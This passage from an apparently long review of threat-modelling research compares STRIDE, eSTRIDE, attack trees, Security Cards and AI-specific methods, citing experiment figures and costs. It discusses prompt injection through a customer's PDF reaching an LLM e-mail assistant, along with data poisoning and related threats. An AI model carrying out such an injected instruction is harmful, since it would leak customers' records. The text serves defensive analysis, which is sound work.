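| 1 | 11 | 18 | 44 | 3 | 29% |
| 8 | 13 | 16 | 44 | 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 26 | 15 | 45 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 45 | 2 | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 47 | 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 23 | 13 | 48 | 4 | 21% |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 52 | 7 | 13% |

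Two strong teams raise the average, and the median team found only 26% of the threats on the reference list. This is surprisingly low, because the list came from the applicable entries in STRIDE's own threat trees, which the students had in front of them and their instructors had told them to use.

Scandariato and colleagues found no threats that the teams regularly forgot in denial of service and information disclosure, the two categories with the most omissions. They had the impression that the number of possible threats overwhelmed the students. The tree for denial of service has 20 end points and the one for information disclosure has 16. The low coverage therefore suggests that people don't get through a long list of questions, which is a problem for a method whose main attraction is that nobody skips one. It provides little evidence about whether STRIDE includes the right questions.

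If the teams overlooked different threats, merging their lists should help. Two average teams that miss threats independently would together cover 1 − 0.64² = 59% of the list, for about 50 person-hours. Whether a single team should work longer is less clear, because the researchers found no relation between a team's hours and the number of valid threats it found. But this is weak evidence against longer sessions. With ten teams, only a correlation of about 0.65 or more would have been statistically significant, and a team may take longer because it is thorough or because it is slow. The discovery model describes what one team gains from its next hour, and measuring that would require recording when the team found each threat.

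The size of the diagram made no visible difference either, and the team with the smallest one came first. This follows from the scoring, since reduction meant that a diagram with one or two elements of each type was enough for nearly full marks. The time spent matching elements to categories was a better guide for planning. The total time was roughly 19 hours plus 2.6 hours for every hour of matching, so a team that had spent three hours matching could expect to need about 27 hours in all.

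### The mistakes the students made

Repudiation caused the most trouble, with about as many invalid threats as valid ones. The markers often rejected a threat because its description was too vague for them to tell whether the attack would work, and each rejection lowered precision. A whiteboard list of short phrases would therefore score very badly, even if the people who wrote it could have explained every phrase.

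The students also concentrated on tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, the categories that produce the most questions. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, note that experts spread their threats more evenly over the six categories. An uneven list may therefore reflect inexperience as much as the questions in STRIDE.

The students in the course did not find the method difficult. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard), the median rating was 2 for drawing the diagram and matching, and 3 for finding threats and writing them up. From these answers and conversations at the final exams, Scandariato and colleagues concluded that the students did not realise how much they had missed. This agrees with the false confidence in the fault-tree experiments, but nobody had asked the students to estimate their own coverage. Tuma and Mbaka planned to ask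 for such estimates in a later experiment.

Teams that rated the search for threats as harder found more valid threats, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that teams get better results when they are aware of how difficult the task really is. A more thorough search could also make the task seem harder, since a team that works through most of a 20-branch tree has more chances to run into difficulty than one that stops after five branches.

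In the third year, four teams of four analysed a version of the system to which they had added access controls. Their diagrams had an average of 47 elements, up from 14, and the teams spent 73.75 hours. Coverage was 0.31 and precision 0.76, both slightly lower than in the first two years. The teams found 0.5 threats per hour, down from 1.8, but with so few teams this difference was not statistically significant. Only one researcher marked these reports. The third year's results make it less likely that coverage is low only for systems with no security, although the course, the product and the marking scheme were the same.

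### Security requirements before and after STRIDE

In the third year, Scandariato and colleagues could also see what the same teams produced before and after using STRIDE. The teams first wrote security requirements, which state what a system must do to stay secure. They used a framework by Haley and colleagues to derive these requirements, which covered authentication (checking who someone is) and authorisation (deciding what that person may do). They then built the controls into the design, applied STRIDE to it and wrote new requirements as part of their misuse cases.

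In the first round, all four teams neglected authentication, although the instructors had explicitly asked for it. The teams assumed users would log in somehow, and none defined what an authenticated customer was. Their authorisation rules covered creating and updating information but not deleting it. The teams also did not plan for a control failing.

After STRIDE, the teams wanted the system to prove its identity to customers as well, so that nobody could set up a fake newspaper site. They asked for passwords that are hard to guess, encrypted transmission of passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. They also added second lines of defence, such as encrypting stored data in case an insider got past the access rules. But some of the new requirements were too low-level and referred to data stores instead of information, which the researchers attribute to the data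 flow diagram.

More thorough requirements are closer to what a company wants from threat modelling than a longer list of threats, but STRIDE may not have caused the improvement. The same teams did both rounds in the same order, so they knew the system better in the second round and had already thought about access once. The misuse-case form also has a section for defences, which prompts people to write a requirement for each threat. The researchers limited the comparison to two topics and did not count anything. They present the result as a preliminary observation and call for a controlled experiment. A good experiment would give half the teams the same number of hours to revise their requirements without STRIDE.

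The first round isn't a proxy for brainstorming either, because Haley's framework is itself a systematic way to derive requirements. The observation therefore compares using the framework alone with using it and then STRIDE.

### Element by element or flow by flow

STRIDE has two variants. In STRIDE per element, analysts examine each part of the diagram on its own, as in the e-mail assistant's 52 questions. In STRIDE per interaction, they examine what passes between parts, such as a command that a gateway receives from another device. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated an earlier comparison of the two with 45 master's students, most of whom were new to threat modelling. They assigned the students at random to a variant and a partner, forming 22 teams. Each team had about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system that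 warns the owner of smoke or a sudden rise in temperature. The original experiment had 110 students in larger teams and allowed about four hours.

| Experiment | Variant | Hours | Valid threats per team | Valid threats per hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | per element | 3.5 | 14.3 | 4.35 | 0.62 |
| Original | per interaction | 3.95 | 11.6 | 3.27 | 0.58 |
| Replication | per element | 2.27 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
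| Replication | per interaction | 1.91 | 5.9 | 3.57 | 0.43 |

The variant that came first in the original experiment came second in the replication. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference in productivity or precision. The original found a significant difference in coverage, which the replication did not measure.

A result that is not significant may mean that two methods are equally good or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. To decide between these, Mbaka and Tuma used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, in this case 0.5 valid threats per hour. The data came nowhere near ruling it out (p = 0.72). Mbaka and Tuma conclude that the productivity of the two groups "is not equivalent", but failing to show equivalence does not establish that the groups differ.

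Their team-by-team results leave the per-interaction group's advantage uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to 3.4 threats per hour. Most of the apparent lead comes from one pair, which found 10 valid and 30 invalid threats in 55 minutes. Without this pair, the group's average falls from 3.57 to 2.8 valid threats per hour, against about 2.6 for the per-element group. A team can choose whichever variant it prefers. The students who worked per interaction mostly "quite liked it", while most of the others did not like theirs.

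Precision was about half of what Scandariato and colleagues had measured, again partly because of a marking rule. The students filled in a table with a row for each threat, and a row without a description or an assumption could count as invalid even when it named the right element and category. One pair handed in 70 rows, and the markers rejected 63. These students also had only a couple of hours and needed only to take part to pass, whereas the earlier teams had ten days and were graded. Comparing the precision of two methods across studies is therefore nearly meaningless.

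Looking at flows should help people notice threats that arise from how parts work together. In *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) examined the threat models that software engineering students at Purdue University made for a copy of a package registry, a service from which programmers download ready-made code. Students who had learned only STRIDE tended to list threats to single components and to discount threats to the system as a whole. A later class, which also had a lecture on systems thinking, considered both. But the lecture may explain little of this difference, because the later class had a new modelling tool and an assignment that asked for fuller reasons. The course also permitted language models, which improved greatly between the first class in 2021 and the last in 2023.

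Even so, the concern is reasonable. The PDF attack on the e-mail assistant passes through four parts of the system. Analysts using STRIDE per interaction would move from one part to the next, but they would still have to put the whole chain together themselves.

### What a valid threat costs

The earlier example of a three-person team that costs $600 an hour implies $200 per person-hour, which the table below uses to convert measured productivity into costs. Mbaka and Tuma timed whole teams, nearly all of them pairs, so the table uses half their productivity rates.

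| Measurement | Valid threats per person-hour | Cost per valid threat |
|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years, finding only | 1.8 | $111 |
| The same, with write-up | 0.9 | $222 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year, finding only | 0.5 | $400 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | 1.25 | $160 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | 1.79 | $112 |

Dividing the total cost by the total number of threats gives $238 in the second row instead of $222, because teams that took longer then count for more. The hourly rate is an assumption, and readers can scale the last column to their own rate. Students may be slower than professionals, but they are also paid less, and these figures apply a professional's wage to the hours students worked.

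The table excludes training time. The three lectures took 7.5 hours per student, or 30 hours for a team of four, which is more than the 25.1 hours a team spent on the analysis. Not all of the lecture time went to STRIDE, and a team trained once can analyse many systems. For a team that will analyse only one system, though, training could double the total time.

Someone also has to read and discard the invalid threats. If this takes six minutes per threat, it costs $20 each time. The per-element teams in the replication reported about two invalid threats for every valid one, which adds about $42 to the cost of a valid threat. For the first ten teams of Scandariato and colleagues, it adds about $5. A good diagram might make this checking quicker or more accurate. After a pilot with 41 students, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) sets out a plan to test this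 by varying whether people have a diagram and advice from a language model when they judge a threat.

Exhaustive analysis is much more expensive. Scandariato and colleagues estimated that one analyst covering every applicable threat at every element would need up to 7 working days for the smallest student diagram and 26 for the largest, or $11,200 to $41,600 at eight hours a day. Much of that money would pay for recording the same eavesdropping threat at each data flow.

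All of these figures are averages, with the set-up effort spread over every threat found. A team in the middle of an analysis needs to know how much effort the next threat will take, which none of these experiments measured. There is also no comparable figure for an unaided brainstorm. It could well be lower for the first few threats, since nobody has to draw a diagram, but that is a guess.

### Attack trees, misuse cases and libraries of threats

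Some methods give people a starting point for their ideas but no checklist. To make an attack tree, analysts write down an attacker's goal and branch out into ways to achieve it. For the e-mail assistant, the goal might be "obtain another firm's orders", with branches for a hidden instruction, a stolen password and a fake sender address. With misuse cases, analysts start from what the system is supposed to do, such as writing a report, and ask how someone could abuse it. Both methods depend on brainstorming by people who know about security, so comparing them shows which starting point works better, but not whether people need one.

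Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases in a study of 63 students. According to Scandariato and colleagues, the results suggest that attack trees might lead people to identify more threats, but the study did not assess whether those threats were correct or relevant. The students did not prefer either technique. The format may partly explain a longer list, since people can split one attack into several branches of a tree and count each branch as a threat.

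Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, extended the comparison to practitioners. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) cites Opdahl and Sindre and Karpati and colleagues for the finding that attack trees "allowed for better analysis than misuse cases". For the student experiment at least, it would be safer to say only that participants found more threats with attack trees.

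Scandariato and colleagues describe several similar experiments, most of which found little difference between the methods:

| What the researchers compared | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse cases and mal-activity diagrams, which show attacks on a business process | 75 students | no significant difference, though students found the diagrams easier to use |
| Misuse cases and misuse case maps, which add the system's architecture | 33 students | no difference in the number of threats, but significantly more countermeasures with the maps |
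| Two libraries of ready-made threats | 7 professionals | no difference in the number or type of threats |

Like a data flow diagram, the maps show where in the system an attack takes place. People who saw the maps found no more threats but thought of more ways to stop them. If the same holds for data flow diagrams, a team that counts only threats will underestimate the benefit of drawing them. The maps were harder to learn, however.

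Meland and colleagues ran the experiment with the two libraries because they had found misuse cases slow and complicated to create from scratch. One library contained complete misuse case diagrams that analysts could reuse, and the other contained short stubs sorted by STRIDE category. With only seven participants, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between the libraries, and because all of them had a library, it can't show how much having one helps.

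Dhillon's company labels each part of a diagram with details such as the programming language, then checks the labelled diagram against a library of 35 ready-made threat patterns. For instance, a process with a web interface brings up the standard attacks on web pages. Citing 30 industrial projects, Dhillon reports that this method finds threats as effectively as STRIDE in less time. This seems plausible, because a narrower set of questions would address the overload that the students experienced, but Scandariato and colleagues point out that he gives no supporting data.

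Even a clear result may not hold when an experiment is repeated. Mbaka and Tuma report that Labunets and colleagues first found a diagram-based method more effective than a text-based one for identifying threats. When the same group repeated the experiment, an equivalence test showed that the threats from the two methods were statistically equivalent in quality. This is one of the few cases where an experiment found evidence of no difference, rather than just failing to detect one.

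### Cards, villains and STRIDE

The Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a comparison that comes closer to brainstorming. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes how more than 250 people, from beginners to professionals, tried three methods on an aircraft maintenance program and a system of drones. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned a second method and applied it to the other.

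One method was a light version of STRIDE that the researchers adopted from the Ford Motor Company. Another was Security Cards, a deck from the University of Washington. Each card names a topic to consider in one of four categories: the human impact of an attack, and the attacker's motives, resources and methods. People don't work through the system in a fixed order. They look through the cards, sort them by how relevant they seem and discuss what comes to mind. This is brainstorming with prompts, and it is the closest that any of these experiments came to an informal session.

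With the third method, Persona non Grata, the team invents a villain and works out his motives, goals, skills and likely attacks. Mead gives the example of "Mike", a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a local authority, applied for a job there and was turned down. Mike steals a control computer, switches off the alarms and releases sewage into parks and rivers. Vitek Boden did much the same in Queensland in 2000.

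| Method | Teams | Types of threat found | Agreement between teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | some types missing | varied greatly |
| Security Cards | 23 | the most types | varied substantially |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | a narrow range | the most consistent |

Teams did not report a majority of the valid threats with any of the three methods. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* adds that the cards produced many false positives, while STRIDE and the personas produced few. The STRIDE teams' findings seemed to depend more on their members' backgrounds than on the method. This is a damaging result for STRIDE, since one reason to prescribe steps is to make the findings depend less on who takes part.

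The result for the cards is the most relevant to brainstorming. Teams with cards found almost every type of threat, but this seems to describe what all 23 card teams found between them, compared with only 13 teams for STRIDE. If each team had a 10% chance of reporting a certain type of threat, whichever method it used, the chance that at least one team reported it would be 1 − 0.9^13 = 75% with 13 teams and 1 − 0.9^23 = 91% with 23. The cards could therefore have come out ahead on this measure without being any better for a single team, which is all a company usually has.

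The false positives are also hard to interpret. The researchers compared each team's threats with the types that professionals had identified, and Mead concedes that threats outside this set "may be false positives or just unusual". The cards are meant to make people think of unusual attacks, so the scoring may count the intended results as false positives. Each team also used two methods in turn, so what it learned while using the first could have helped it with the second.

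The institute responded by combining the methods into a hybrid. People who use, build and defend the system first brainstorm around the cards, keeping even the unlikely ideas. They then drop villains and attacks that they cannot make realistic, and write up the rest with the actor, target, action and result. Brainstorming also came first in the worked case's mixed plan, but it is unknown whether that order works as well with real people. Mead (2021) reports in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* that the institute applied the hybrid to a medium-sized real project, but tailored it so much to the project managers' interests that no general conclusions were possible. At that point, trying the methods on machine-learning systems was still only an idea.

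### Threats of unequal worth

The experiments measured how fast people find threats and what kinds of mistakes they make, but nearly all gave every valid threat the same weight. Scandariato and colleagues did not teach risk assessment in their course. The Software Engineering Institute came a little closer to measuring importance by checking which of the threat types listed by professionals the teams had found, but a type that professionals list does not necessarily do much damage.

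The omission could reverse a ranking. Suppose that 5 of 60 threats account for 80% of the expected loss. A team that finds 15 threats, including those five, covers 25% of the threats and can prevent at least 80% of the loss, while a team that finds only the other 55 covers 92% and can prevent only 20%.

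## Industrial case studies of the number and detail of threats

If a handful of threats account for most of the expected loss, a team should look for those first. Analysts who use STRIDE rank threats only at the end, so they can spend hours on threats they then discard. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE (extended STRIDE), in which analysts decide what matters most before they search. A longer version of the paper, with the same title, adds a second company. Both companies are in the vehicle industry, and both analysed conventional systems.

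In eSTRIDE, analysts first draw an ordinary data flow diagram. They then list the assets (the things worth protecting) and rate the priority of each one's confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, medium or low. For the important assets, they add to the diagram where the asset starts and ends up, what kind of connection carries it, and which defences they assume are already in place.

During the search, the analysts follow each important asset along its path instead of visiting every element. They also remove entries from the table that matches elements to threat categories. In the researchers' example, a software update for a truck, only the integrity of the software has high priority, so the analysts skip information disclosure and denial of service. They keep spoofing and elevation of privilege because these can endanger confidentiality, integrity or availability. For each remaining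 question, they work out an attack scenario and discuss whether it is feasible.

Suppose the company with the e-mail assistant gives high priority only to the confidentiality of its customer records. The records travel from their data store through the assistant and the report sender to the customer. This path has seven elements, which leaves 11 of the 52 questions. But the PDF attack enters through a customer's message, which is not on that path. The analysts might still find the attack by asking how the assistant could disclose a record, but they would no longer ask who could tamper with the messages it reads.

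eSTRIDE relies on the assumption that serious threats lie along the paths of important assets. Tuma and colleagues did not test this, though they found nothing to contradict it in their two cases. It is a riskier assumption for systems that are open to prompt injection.

### Updating the software in a truck

The first company makes trucks, buses and construction equipment and has more than 100,000 employees. Its system lets a driver or technician update a truck's control units, the small computers that run functions such as the speed limiter, without visiting a workshop. The user plugs a WiFi dongle into the truck, downloads the software with a phone app and installs it.

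A team of three used STRIDE and a team of four used eSTRIDE. Each team had a facilitator, a security expert and someone who knew the system well, and the eSTRIDE team also had a trainee. Six of the seven people had security training or considered themselves experts, but five had never taken part in a threat analysis session. After three hours of training, the teams had two three-hour sessions to draw the system and find threats.

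The researchers accepted a threat if the team had put it in the right place on the diagram, kept to its own assumptions, and given either a realistic attack scenario or a vulnerability. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13, but 15 of the STRIDE team's threats had neither a scenario nor a vulnerability.

| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 4 | 8 | 4 |
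| Medium priority | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| All valid threats | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Too little information to judge | 15 | 0 | – |
| Time spent | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | |
| Valid threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | |

Both teams recorded a threat that the phone app could disclose information. The STRIDE team wrote that the credentials could be lost and the phone could be hacked. The eSTRIDE team named the data an attacker could collect and what the attacker could then reach without the usual connection, though the researchers blanked out the names. The recordings show that the eSTRIDE team had discussed how an attacker could collect the data, while the STRIDE team agreed that the phone was hackable and moved on.

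The STRIDE team's version resembles the entries on the whiteboard for the e-mail assistant, although it came from a structured analysis. Only 44% of that team's entries included a scenario or vulnerability, compared with all of the eSTRIDE team's. The threat counts, 27 and 13, do not show this difference in detail.

Tuma and colleagues also checked how the eSTRIDE team had handled the 15 vague threats. The team had worked out a possible attack for eight of them and judged each attack infeasible. It had skipped six because eSTRIDE's rules excluded them. The last was a high-priority threat, which the team had described properly. So the detail helped the team reject threats as well as confirm them. A developer who received the STRIDE team's list would have had to investigate all 15 to find the one that mattered.

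At their most focused, both teams took about five minutes to develop a scenario, check it against an assumption, and discuss its consequence and feasibility. At that pace, 15 threats would take an hour and a quarter. The STRIDE team finished about an hour before the other team, so it could have worked out most of its vague threats in this much detail in the time left. Its member who knew the system best also arrived half an hour late on the last day, and the others worked quickly in the meantime. The vagueness may therefore have been due more to the circumstances that afternoon than to STRIDE.

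The researchers marked the same analysis differently in the two papers. In 2019 they put the 15 threats in a separate category, which gave both teams a precision of 100%. In the longer paper they counted those threats as invalid, mostly for lack of information, and the STRIDE team's precision fell to 44%.

The STRIDE team also missed four of the eight high-priority threats that the other team found. It had considered those parts of the diagram but found no attack, and in one case it noted that repudiation was "not a problem". A reviewer could see from the record that the team had considered the question, but would also have missed the threat if they trusted the team's answer.

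### Serious threats at a second company

The second company is younger and smaller, and develops and tests technology for self-driving vehicles. Its system was a simulator that feeds artificial sensor data to a component and measures how well the component performs. Two teams of three people knew the simulator well but had little security background, so they had longer sessions of about five hours.

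| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Medium priority | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| Low priority | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| All valid threats | 40 | 32 | 14 |
| Invalid threats | 12 | 14 | – |
| Time spent | 7 h | 5 h 45 min | |
| Valid threats per hour | 5.7 | 5.6 | |

The teams again found threats at almost the same hourly rate, and the eSTRIDE team again found at least twice as many high-priority threats. The researchers assigned the priorities themselves and discussed doubtful cases with the companies.

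The second company provides the better evidence for eSTRIDE. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team had an extra member and worked 80 minutes longer, so some of its lead may simply reflect more work. Pricing everyone's time at $200 an hour, as before, takes this into account:

| Team | Person-hours | Cost per valid threat | Cost per high-priority threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck update, STRIDE | 11.5 | $192 | $575 |
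| Truck update, eSTRIDE | 20.7 | $318 | $517 |
| Simulator, STRIDE | 21.0 | $105 | $700 |
| Simulator, eSTRIDE | 17.3 | $108 | $230 |

At the truck maker, finding a high-priority threat took nearly the same effort with both methods. At the second company, it took a third as much effort with eSTRIDE as with the other method.

eSTRIDE did not bring the serious threats to light any sooner. At the truck maker, that team spent 2 hours 35 minutes on its diagram and assets, while the STRIDE team started searching after 1 hour 10 minutes. By the end of the first working session, the STRIDE team had three high-priority threats and the eSTRIDE team had one, which it had noticed while discussing the assets. A company that could afford only that one session would have done better with STRIDE. Tuma and colleagues suggest starting at the outer edges of the system, where outside parties and less trusted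 parts connect to it, because many of the high-priority threats were there.

The researchers had no reference list, so they could not measure coverage, but the overlap between the teams' lists allows a rough estimate of the total number of threats. At the truck maker, the teams listed 12 and 13 threats with 6 in common, which suggests a total of 26, and together they found 19. At the second company, the estimated total is 91, of which the teams found 58. By that estimate, the STRIDE team found 44% of the threats and the eSTRIDE team 35%, not far from the students' average coverage of 36%. For high-priority threats alone, the second company's figures suggest a total of 22 or 23, of which the teams found 17. These estimates may be too high, because the two methods direct people towards different threats, which reduces the overlap.

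The second company's employees found threats about twice as fast as the truck maker's, probably because they spent little time discussing whether attacks were feasible. The truck maker's employees sometimes got stuck discussing the feasibility of a single threat. But only 29% of the second company's valid threats had high priority, compared with 48% at the truck maker. Its employees also reported more duplicates, which made up 18 of their 26 invalid threats. A security expert could remove duplicates in far less time than doing the whole analysis would take.

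The teams found it harder to rank the threats. The STRIDE team at the second company gave its threats the same priority as the researchers did in only 32% of cases, compared with 73% at the truck maker, and half of its ratings were too high. A team like this can't safely rely on its own ranking to decide which threats to fix. That eSTRIDE worked so well there is somewhat surprising, because it requires people to set priorities before they start. Perhaps people find it easier to judge which data matters than how dangerous an attack is.

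### What two teams per company cannot show

Each company had one team per method, so any difference in results could be due to the teams rather than the methods. This is a serious problem because ten student teams who used the same method on the same system found anywhere from 8 to 53 valid threats. If the methods were equally good and only the teams differed, the eSTRIDE team would still find more high-priority threats at both companies one time in four. With five companies, the chance of it finding more at all of them would be one in 32.

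The researchers had also helped to invent eSTRIDE, and they chose the members of the first two teams and marked the threats themselves. They add that the people using eSTRIDE may have realised it was the new method and tried harder. They reduced the risk of biased marking by reviewing doubtful cases with the companies' experts.

The recordings are more informative than the counts because they show how a threat ended up vague and what happened when another team discussed it properly. No team simply brainstormed for five hours, so the recordings don't show whether people who did that would have done worse.

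### Thirty-seven minutes each in New York

*The Battle for New York* describes how Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modelling in 2017 to New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. Of its 67 employees, 25 completed the study, and none had used a threat modelling method before. They had mostly focused on important services, such as the city's website, or on complying with security rules. Thirteen were unsure which policies or programmes applied when they assessed the city's security. Participants typically assessed risk only during audits and when the city first approved a system.

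The researchers taught participants the Center of Gravity method, which comes from military strategy. The analyst states an objective, lists the assets that support it and picks the one the others depend on. She writes down what that asset does, what it needs to do it, and what could deprive it of each of those things. She then considers who or what could exploit each weakness and writes a defence plan.

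Each participant attended a one-hour class and then applied the method individually to their own job, with a researcher present. The analysis took 37 minutes on average. A structured method can therefore take as little time as a brainstorm, at least when each person analyses only the part of the organisation they already know.

The participants proposed 147 defensive measures. They reported that 33% were new, 31% improved on existing measures and 36% were already in place. The total apparently counts a measure once for each person who proposed it, since the 25 plans contained an average of 5.9 measures each, or about 147 altogether. For instance, seven people recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

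Two senior managers judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats, but that only 16 were detailed enough to put into practice. One plan that lacked detail called for a tested backup system and better ways to control and undo changes, but didn't explain how to achieve them. One participant, who finished in 22 minutes, said he would need much more time to develop his ideas fully. Stevens et al. suggest that coworkers could question one another until their plans are specific enough.

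After 30 days, 21 participants said they had carried out at least one of their measures, and 20 said they used ideas from the method in their daily work. Within a week of the sessions, six of them had turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, which managers later made official. After 120 days, the researchers examined system logs and incident reports:

| New measure | Result within 120 days |
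|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication for 80 accounts | stopped attackers from taking over 5 privileged accounts |
| 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring | detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| 24-hour trial that invited outside researchers to look for flaws | found 3 unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server |

Few studies of threat modelling follow the results as far as real attacks. The city's study does, but its figures measure how well the defences worked, and the defences would have worked equally well however people had thought of them. The study had no comparison group. The city might also have got multi-factor authentication by giving 25 employees an hour each to list what needed fixing and then pooling their answers.

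Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures were straightforward, but consider this an important finding because the organisation had followed the official standards and still lacked the measures. This suggests that the staff had needed expert knowledge less than time to think and managers who would act on their ideas, both of which a brainstorm could supply. However, 12 of the 25 said the method had made them aware of something they had never considered, and several valued having a structure for difficult problems.

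### Thirty projects and a library of patterns

*Developer-Driven Threat Modeling* (Dhillon, 2011) describes the experience of EMC, a data storage company. Dhillon claims that EMC's pattern library is as effective as STRIDE and takes less time. He bases this claim on about 30 projects, more than any other industrial case study, but the evidence is the weakest because he gives no supporting data.

The claim that the library is as effective as STRIDE is one practitioner's opinion of his own company's method. The 30 projects could have provided good evidence if some teams had used STRIDE on the same systems and someone had counted the hours and the valid threats. "As effective" could mean that the teams found as many threats, that they found equally serious ones, or that they were satisfied. All 30 projects could also have missed a threat outside the library's 35 patterns, and the library would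 have seemed just as effective.

A library narrows the questions and also gives developers written descriptions of attacks, so they don't have to invent them. That should save time and make their threats more specific, though they would still have to work out which components of their own system each attack affects. Asking fewer questions may not speed up the search by itself. In the two case studies by Tuma and colleagues, the teams with the pruned table found 5.0 and 9.4 valid threats per hour of searching, compared with 5.1 and 9.4 for the teams with the full table.

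Microsoft's evidence for STRIDE has the same weakness. Shostack, then a Microsoft employee, wrote in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that the company's methods had been effective at finding security flaws in product designs. But Tuma and colleagues point out that Microsoft has published no evidence that STRIDE per element is effective. EMC and Microsoft each recommended a different method based on their own experience, and outsiders have no figures for choosing between them.

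## Comparisons of methods on AI systems

Several groups have applied more than one method to the same AI system, so outsiders have at least a few figures. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, working with the small German company mentioned earlier that turns its customers' e-mails into market reports. They count three of the system's ten processes as using a language model, though their analysis covers four: reading PDF attachments, processing e-mails, preparing customer records and writing the reports.

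The researchers searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers to eight and picked three methods from them. The AI-as-a-Service framework sorts a system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group. ADMIn (Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input) lists known attacks on each of those three targets. With ThreatFinderAI, the user draws the system and the software looks up each asset in several catalogues.

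The researchers carried out all three analyses themselves. They then sorted the threats under the headings in the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, and judged that every heading except vector and embedding weaknesses applied to the system. The numbers in this table are counts of the processes and data flows where they placed a threat.

| OWASP heading | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
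|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Data and model poisoning | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Supply chain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improper output handling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total places | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| Headings covered | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

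Together, the three analyses still cover only four headings. A team that had used ADMIn first would have learned from the other two methods about more places where an attacker could steal or corrupt data, but not about any new kind of threat. The extra places are of some use, since a developer has to know where to put a defence, but two more analyses are a lot of work to find them.

The difference between three headings and four may also be smaller than it looks. It is surprising to miss prompt injection in a system that feeds customers' PDFs to a language model, but the AI-as-a-Service framework does list evasion, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues define as manipulating outside input to alter the model's behaviour or bypass its intended processing. That is close to a definition of prompt injection. They left a threat out of a category whenever the match was unclear, so a more lenient marker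 might have given all three methods the same score.

None of the analyses covered the other five headings. The researchers attribute the supply-chain omission to the methods' catalogues and diagrams, which have no entries for third-party libraries and similar parts. The narrow scope probably contributed too, because the four processes and their flows include neither the model's supplier nor its libraries. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people rarely notice what a diagram omits.

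Overlooking misinformation is harder to excuse, because anyone who hears that a language model writes market reports will soon wonder whether it makes up the figures, even without a catalogue. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues worry that people who use such output may trust it too much and stop checking it. They want future methods to trace where a wrong output would travel and who has to catch it.

### What the developers thought they would have missed

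Seven of the company's developers read a report on the three analyses and rated each method on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI received the highest scores on all seven questions, including the one about the effort of regular use. All three methods did worst on threats involving people's behaviour.

The developers scored ThreatFinderAI and the AI-as-a-Service framework higher than ADMIn for revealing threats that the team would otherwise have missed. This measure bears directly on whether a structured method is worth the effort. In their comments, they described prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable threats to identify. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and doubted that the team would have noticed leaks through cloud services on its own.

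The comments don't fit the scores very well. The ADMIn analysis included prompt injection and the AI-as-a-Service analysis did not, yet the developers thought they had learned less from ADMIn. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that the other two methods have more detailed catalogues, which describe each threat and the assets it affects. If so, the scores depended more on how specific the descriptions were than on how many kinds of threat the analysis covered.

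The developers also answered after reading the report, and nobody had asked them to list the threats first. They could therefore only guess what they would have thought of without it, and people tend to be bad at this. Half an hour of brainstorming at a whiteboard before the report went round would have provided the missing comparison and taken 3.5 person-hours.

The survey is more convincing as evidence about what would persuade developers to use a method. The developers surveyed wanted templates, a short training session and a link to the ticket system they already use to track their work. But they had not used any of the methods, so their views on effort are expectations, and the researchers do not report how many hours their own analyses took.

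### Ordinary weaknesses in a system that uses AI

That comparison included neither plain STRIDE nor MAESTRO. The Japan Network Security Association (JNSA) planned to apply both to the same systems, along with a version of STRIDE that adds AI threats, and to describe the merits and drawbacks of each. Yuichi Hattori (服部, 2026), who leads its AI security working group, presented the results in *AIを利用したシステムに対する脅威モデリング手法の評価とAIセキュリティWGの活動について* ("Evaluation of threat modelling methods for systems that use AI, and the activities of the AI security working group").

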